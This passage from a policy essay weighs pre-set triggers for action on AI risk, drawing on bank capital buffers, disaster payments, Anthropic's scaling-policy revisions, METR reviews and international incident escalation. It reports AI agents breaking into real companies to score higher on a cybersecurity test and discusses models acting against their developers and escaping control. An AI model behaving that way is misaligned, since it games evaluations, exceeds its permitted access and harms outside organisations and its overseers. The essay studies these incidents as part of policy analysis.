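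A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. The formula is only a starting point, and the committee asks regulators to use "guided discretion". Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (*The countercyclical capital buffer*, 2020) studied what 33 countries did. Seven, including the United Kingdom and Ireland, required a buffer although their credit gaps were far below zero. Six others, including Germany and Sweden, at times set a lower buffer than the formula gave.

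Regulators had good reason to distrust the formula, because the calculated trend also rises during a long credit boom, and the gap can then stay negative for years even when debt is dangerously high. Hong Kong partly solved this by adding other indicators. The result of its formula rises with credit and property prices and falls with signs of stress, such as a jump in the interest rates banks charge each other. This gives regulators a signal for releasing the buffer as well as for building it. Most other countries said little about when they would release theirs.

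In 2020 almost every country in the study that had a buffer lowered it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) covers a different group of 27 members, only eight of which had a buffer or had announced one. Six of the eight released it completely, one reduced it and one left it unchanged. Banks whose requirements fell seem to have lent more than other banks, but the result depends on which other factors the analysis includes. Governments were also supporting borrowers heavily, so nobody can say how much lending releasing the buffers preserved.

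About half the regulators in a follow-up survey thought their buffers had been too low when the pandemic began. Excessive lending did not cause the pandemic, so even a perfect credit gap would not have predicted it. Some regulators have responded by requiring a buffer in normal times. The Bank of England already did this before the pandemic. It set the normal level at about 1% and raised it to about 2% in December 2019. Regulators can release a buffer at once but usually give banks a year's notice of an increase, so it makes sense to build buffers early.

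### What the better triggers had in common

The Bangladesh payments were fast because the agency had secured the money and chosen the recipients and the amount before the river rose. The pandemic bonds also had money ready, but that was not enough, because their managers still had to divide it among 64 countries after the trigger was met. American unemployment offices already knew how to pay people, but the states had to provide half the money and often refused. A government preparing for an AI emergency should therefore check every step from the signpost to the person who acts.

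Triggers also work better when they use simple public data. Anyone can follow a river gauge or the national unemployment rate and plan around it. The bonds needed an outside company to calculate a growth rate from patchy reports, and few people could have predicted the result. But simple data can still measure the wrong thing. The insured unemployment rate is easy to calculate, yet it falls when people use up their regular benefits, even if they are still out of work.

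Testing a threshold on past events reveals some of these mistakes, but past events are a good guide only if the next one resembles them. The benefit simulations showed that a recession warning based on single states would fire far too often. The designers of the pandemic bonds also used historical data, in consultation with the World Health Organization, but their terms suited neither an Ebola epidemic concentrated in one country nor a coronavirus that spread around the world within weeks.

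### How far the lessons apply to AI

The main limit of the analogy is that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes on which to test a signpost. Forecasters can count how many past floods they would have caught, because fifty years of records contain about ten one-in-five-year floods. Officials could not check the 80% detection rate assumed in the invented $1,000 billion example until disasters had happened.

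Officials could learn about the false-alarm rate from years without a disaster, but only slowly. In the example, preparation stops being worth its price if that rate is above about 12.7%. Suppose each year without a disaster counts as one independent test. If the true rate were 12.7%, the chance of no false alarms in 22 such years would be about 5%, because 0.873²² ≈ 0.05. Officials would therefore need about 22 such years without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was lower. By then, AI systems will have changed so much that results from the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones.

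The problem is smaller for job losses, because AI layoffs would appear in the same unemployment figures as any others, and economists can test a benefit ladder, or the unemployment tiers that Anthropic proposes, on past recessions. Those tests would be least reliable for a lasting fall in the demand for labour, which no modern recession has caused. Legislators can still avoid the known mistake of requiring unemployment to be higher than in previous years, which would end people's benefits once high unemployment became permanent.

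Officials can partly test triggers for accidents and attacks against smaller incidents. For example, they could ask whether a proposed trigger would have fired during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when, and on whose information. If it would not have fired, they would need to fix it. Even if it would have, it might still fail to fire in a larger disaster of a different kind, as the pandemic bonds' designers discovered with diseases.

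Most of these triggers also release money, so their false alarms do less harm than a mistaken restriction on AI companies would. The closest parallel to such a restriction is raising banks' capital requirements, which imposes a cost on an industry before any harm has occurred. Regulators seldom followed the formula for doing so. The record therefore supports automatic payments much better than automatic restrictions. When nobody knows what form the next shock will take, the record also supports keeping some protection in place at all times, as the Bank of England does.

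## Who decides that a trigger has been met, and whether they act

Families on the Jamuna River got their money once the flood forecast passed a set threshold, without a new vote or an appeal for funds. Bank regulators could overrule the credit-gap formula and often did. A government planning costly action against an AI danger can copy either arrangement, or it can ask an expert body to determine whether the danger is real.

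### Rules, experts and politicians

| Design | Speed | Likely errors | Risk of capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Immediate, once the figures are out | Acts on a number that no longer measures the danger | Companies lobby over the formula or manipulate the figure | Legislators approved it, but nobody answers for a particular mistake |
| Finding by an expert body | Days to months | Experts wait for better evidence or share a blind spot | Experts depend on companies for data and future jobs | Good for questions of fact, weaker for costly choices |
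| Political discretion | Hours to never | Leaders ignore an inconvenient warning or overreact to a vivid one | Donors, lobbyists, and leaders who gain from the danger | Strongest, because voters can remove whoever decided |

One advantage of an automatic rule is speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But a rule also acts quickly on false alarms, some of which a review could catch. In the invented $1,000 billion example, a prepared government that acts automatically on its signpost gains $2.3 billion on average, before the $1 billion cost of preparing. If a panel reviewed every alarm and correctly threw out half of the false ones, the gain would rise to about $4.75 billion. The panel would still be an improvement if it also wrongly rejected up to a third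 of the real alarms, or if the delay cut the share of damage averted from a half to about 35%.

Politicians could do better or worse than the rule. If they rejected 80% of false alarms and half of real alarms, the gain would be $2.6 billion. If they ignored three-quarters of real alarms, the gain would be $0.8 billion, and the preparation would not be worth its cost.

A government can combine the designs. Extra testing can start automatically when figures reach a set level, and the costly programme can start after an expert finding unless legislators vote to stop it within, say, ten days. This leaves the final decision with politicians without letting a failure to schedule a vote block the response. Emergency powers need the opposite default, taking effect only if legislators vote for them, because the greater danger there is a leader who wants to use them.

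Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a mixture of this kind in November 2026. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, for research on better models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government that power but doubts that any procedure can remove contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather the government made those judgements than the companies.

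### If-then commitments

AI companies have run the main test of pre-set triggers for AI so far. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place, or stop work, if a model shows a specific capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing one. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that developer would have to pause development as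 its models approached the tripwire.

The promise is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on how likely dangerous models are. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards next year, while a sceptic expects the company to do little more than run some tests.

Those tests are the difficult part, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices use the model to try to build and release a real weapon. Researchers can give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless germ, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers therefore ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, though answering them is easier than guiding a novice through the work. A model that answers poorly is probably safe, but good answers don't establish that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests suggest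 that the tripwire is near.

By the time he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce one. The policies differed in how firmly they tied a capability to a response. OpenAI said it would release only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards, and would stop developing any that scored above "high". Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but decided case by case which safeguards each capability required. Anterola and colleagues cite a later count by METR, which found that nine of twelve companies' policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. These policies are voluntary, so each company decides for itself whether it has to stop, even though it would lose money by stopping.

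### How Anthropic changed its promise

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

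Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whether Anthropic will delay a dangerous model now depends partly on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
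| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could make two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, happen in one year.

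The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. This case is likely. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them, so it could not make a strong public case for joint action. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more dangerous models. A RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. In the new policy, Anthropic also argued that if careful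 developers stop and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Anthropic says the old policy led it to build filters that block dangerous requests about weapons, and to switch on stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and these policies helped shape the transparency rules in California, New York and the EU.

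Critics say Anthropic gave up the most important part of its pledge, which Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described as a promise to stop building tools the company could not control. An earlier provision allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits that provision with being conditional and transparent, but calls it a relaxation of commitments. If every company makes its caution depend on what the others do, each can justify continuing by pointing to a less careful rival.

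Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause would reduce the total risk only modestly. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic revised its promise before reaching the levels where it expected the cost to be high. It built the safeguards it did at what it calls a reasonable cost. Experience so far suggests that voluntary commitments can produce cheap safeguards, but gives little reason to rely on them when restraint would be expensive.

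Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the recent changes included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens the company's commitment.

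The same two executives decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If their case rests largely on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. That is a useful check, but everyone involved is inside the company or tied to it.

### Why people dispute thresholds

As a model approaches a threshold, it can become harder to tell whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic has had this problem with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk is high, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

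Companies also set different thresholds. For cyberattacks, OpenAI has a second, "critical" level for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help, and Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't verify that a model is below a threshold or compare companies' claims. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard with a shared way of measuring it, which any company could make stricter for itself. They think this is already feasible for automated AI research, where one measure of the pace of progress could cover all three companies' wording.

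Mengesha points out that precise triggers reduce managers' freedom to respond to competitors and weaken their position in negotiations with regulators. False alarms also create pressure to relax the standard. Managers who expect these problems have good reason to keep the triggers vague.

Even people who want to cooperate may fail if they don't know where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could make non-binding pledges and then pay into a common fund. Everyone in the group lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it. When players knew only that it lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed and the groups almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

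A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose ten people will each lose $15 if their fund is too small. If everyone knows the fund needs $100 and nine people have paid $90 in total, the last person can save $15 by paying $10. But if the fund is equally likely to need any amount from $50 to $150, an extra dollar cuts the risk of falling short by one percentage point. On average, that saves the group $1.50 but saves the person who pays it only 15 cents.

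In a follow-up experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible tipping points. Players began to cooperate reliably only once the range was small, rather than improving gradually as it narrowed. If AI companies behave similarly, better measurements may not change what they do until most of the uncertainty is gone.

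Mengesha thinks AI safety has the same weakness. The comparison is imperfect, because a few large companies that deal with each other for years may build trust more easily than ten strangers in a laboratory, but may also gain more by defecting. A common minimum threshold would at least give the companies something to coordinate on, although nobody would know whether it was set at the right level.

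### Can outsiders check?

A METR review published in October 2026 tested outside verification in practice. The review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' wishes was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

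The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, but it included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments. That is a good sign about this case, but the veto would matter more if the findings were worse.

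METR had much more access for a second review, in November, of the risk from automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two well-informed parties with much of the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a trigger had been met, even when they agreed about the danger.

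Outside review produced candid information here, but METR can't order a company to do anything. Amodei compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to supervisors embedded in banks, though bank supervisors have legal authority. For METR's findings to have the same force, a regulator would need the power to act on them and a rule for what happens when the reviewer and the company disagree.

### What the warnings of 2026 set off

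Many people had expected an event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to change policy. In the break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked real companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In the same month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

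On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some records. The company found a fourth break-in in August while collecting files for METR, then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The fourth break-in happened in January, so a trigger that depended on the company noticing it would have been met about seven months late.

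On 30 September, a U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president testified. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gives the text. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

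| Response | Who decided | Had anyone fixed it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | OpenAI | Apparently not |
| Anthropic searches its records | Anthropic | Apparently not |
| Senate hearing | Senators | No |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The agency | The power existed, but using it was a choice |
| California's lawsuit | The state | The law existed, but suing was a choice |
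| Anthropic delays its next model | Anthropic | No |

None of the slowdowns seems to have followed from a published trigger, partly because companies' if-then commitments mostly concern what a model can do, while the July warning concerned what agents had done. Officials can learn of such an event through incident-reporting laws, but those laws don't require anyone to slow down afterwards. The lawsuit came about four months after the break-in. At the growth rate METR reports, the length of task that AI can complete more than doubles in that time.

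The last response in the table took longest. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons to slow down, the break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety than it had at the time, so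 it set the threshold and acted on it in the same step.

In a model by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because research continued while pretraining was delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei recommends for the industry. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working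 with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and these measures add far less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But the measures can also lead to more safety work. If 100 people spend even six weeks on safety work they would not otherwise have done, that adds up to more than eleven years of one person's time. The waiting period is also a rule set in advance, though Anthropic decides which models are advanced enough for it to apply.

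Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a wider criticism in September, after an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so only a law or an agreement is likely to make pacing predictable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. They might still face resistance from the White House.

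### Action between states

National law can't settle when one government should warn another. In April 2026, Gomez, Ball and colleagues proposed a common test in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Officials work through eight criteria in a fixed order. They first ask whether the incident is in scope and whether it belongs to a short list of threats that call for immediate escalation. If it isn't on that list, they consider how severe the harm is and whether it could spread across borders or become irreversible. The result is full international mobilisation, an alert to other countries, or no action.

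Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten real incidents, along with altered versions of them, and compared it with existing rules in California and the EU. They found three faults that could make officials miss or misjudge a serious incident:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm:** a developer can see that someone has stolen a model, but not what the thief later does with it.
- **Judging each incident alone:** manipulation or psychological harm may become serious only through thousands of small cases.
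- **Using legal wording as a threshold:** officials under time pressure can't quickly measure an "infringement" of fundamental rights.

To correct the first fault, they would escalate at once if an AI system escaped its developer's control, if someone stole a dangerous model, or if a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction. The July break-in would probably have met the first of these conditions, even though it did little damage. The second fault is harder to correct because no single developer sees the whole pattern. For example, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered one disinformation campaign linked to Russian military intelligence, but no developer's systems had shown any sign of it.

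The framework deliberately leaves each government free to choose its response. That should make it easier to adopt, but governments could all agree that an incident was serious and then do nothing. To address this gap, Mengesha proposes that companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance with a public registry, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act. The registry could reveal plans that conflict, or a job that everyone had left to someone else. Mengesha suggests that disclosure alone might improve coordination considerably, without a binding treaty.

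In March 2026 Chatham House, a London foreign affairs institute, discussed a more ambitious idea: agreements that governments draft before a crisis. Rivals who would refuse to sign such an agreement today might sign it within days of a disaster, when they would have no time to negotiate one from scratch. Drafting costs little and commits no government to signing. But a draft written for one kind of disaster may fit the next one badly, and officials would have to revise it as AI changed.

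The United States and China have taken a smaller step, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the White House's moves towards it in September. A hotline would let officials share a warning within minutes, but the two governments would still have to decide which incidents justify a call and whether to believe each other's warnings.
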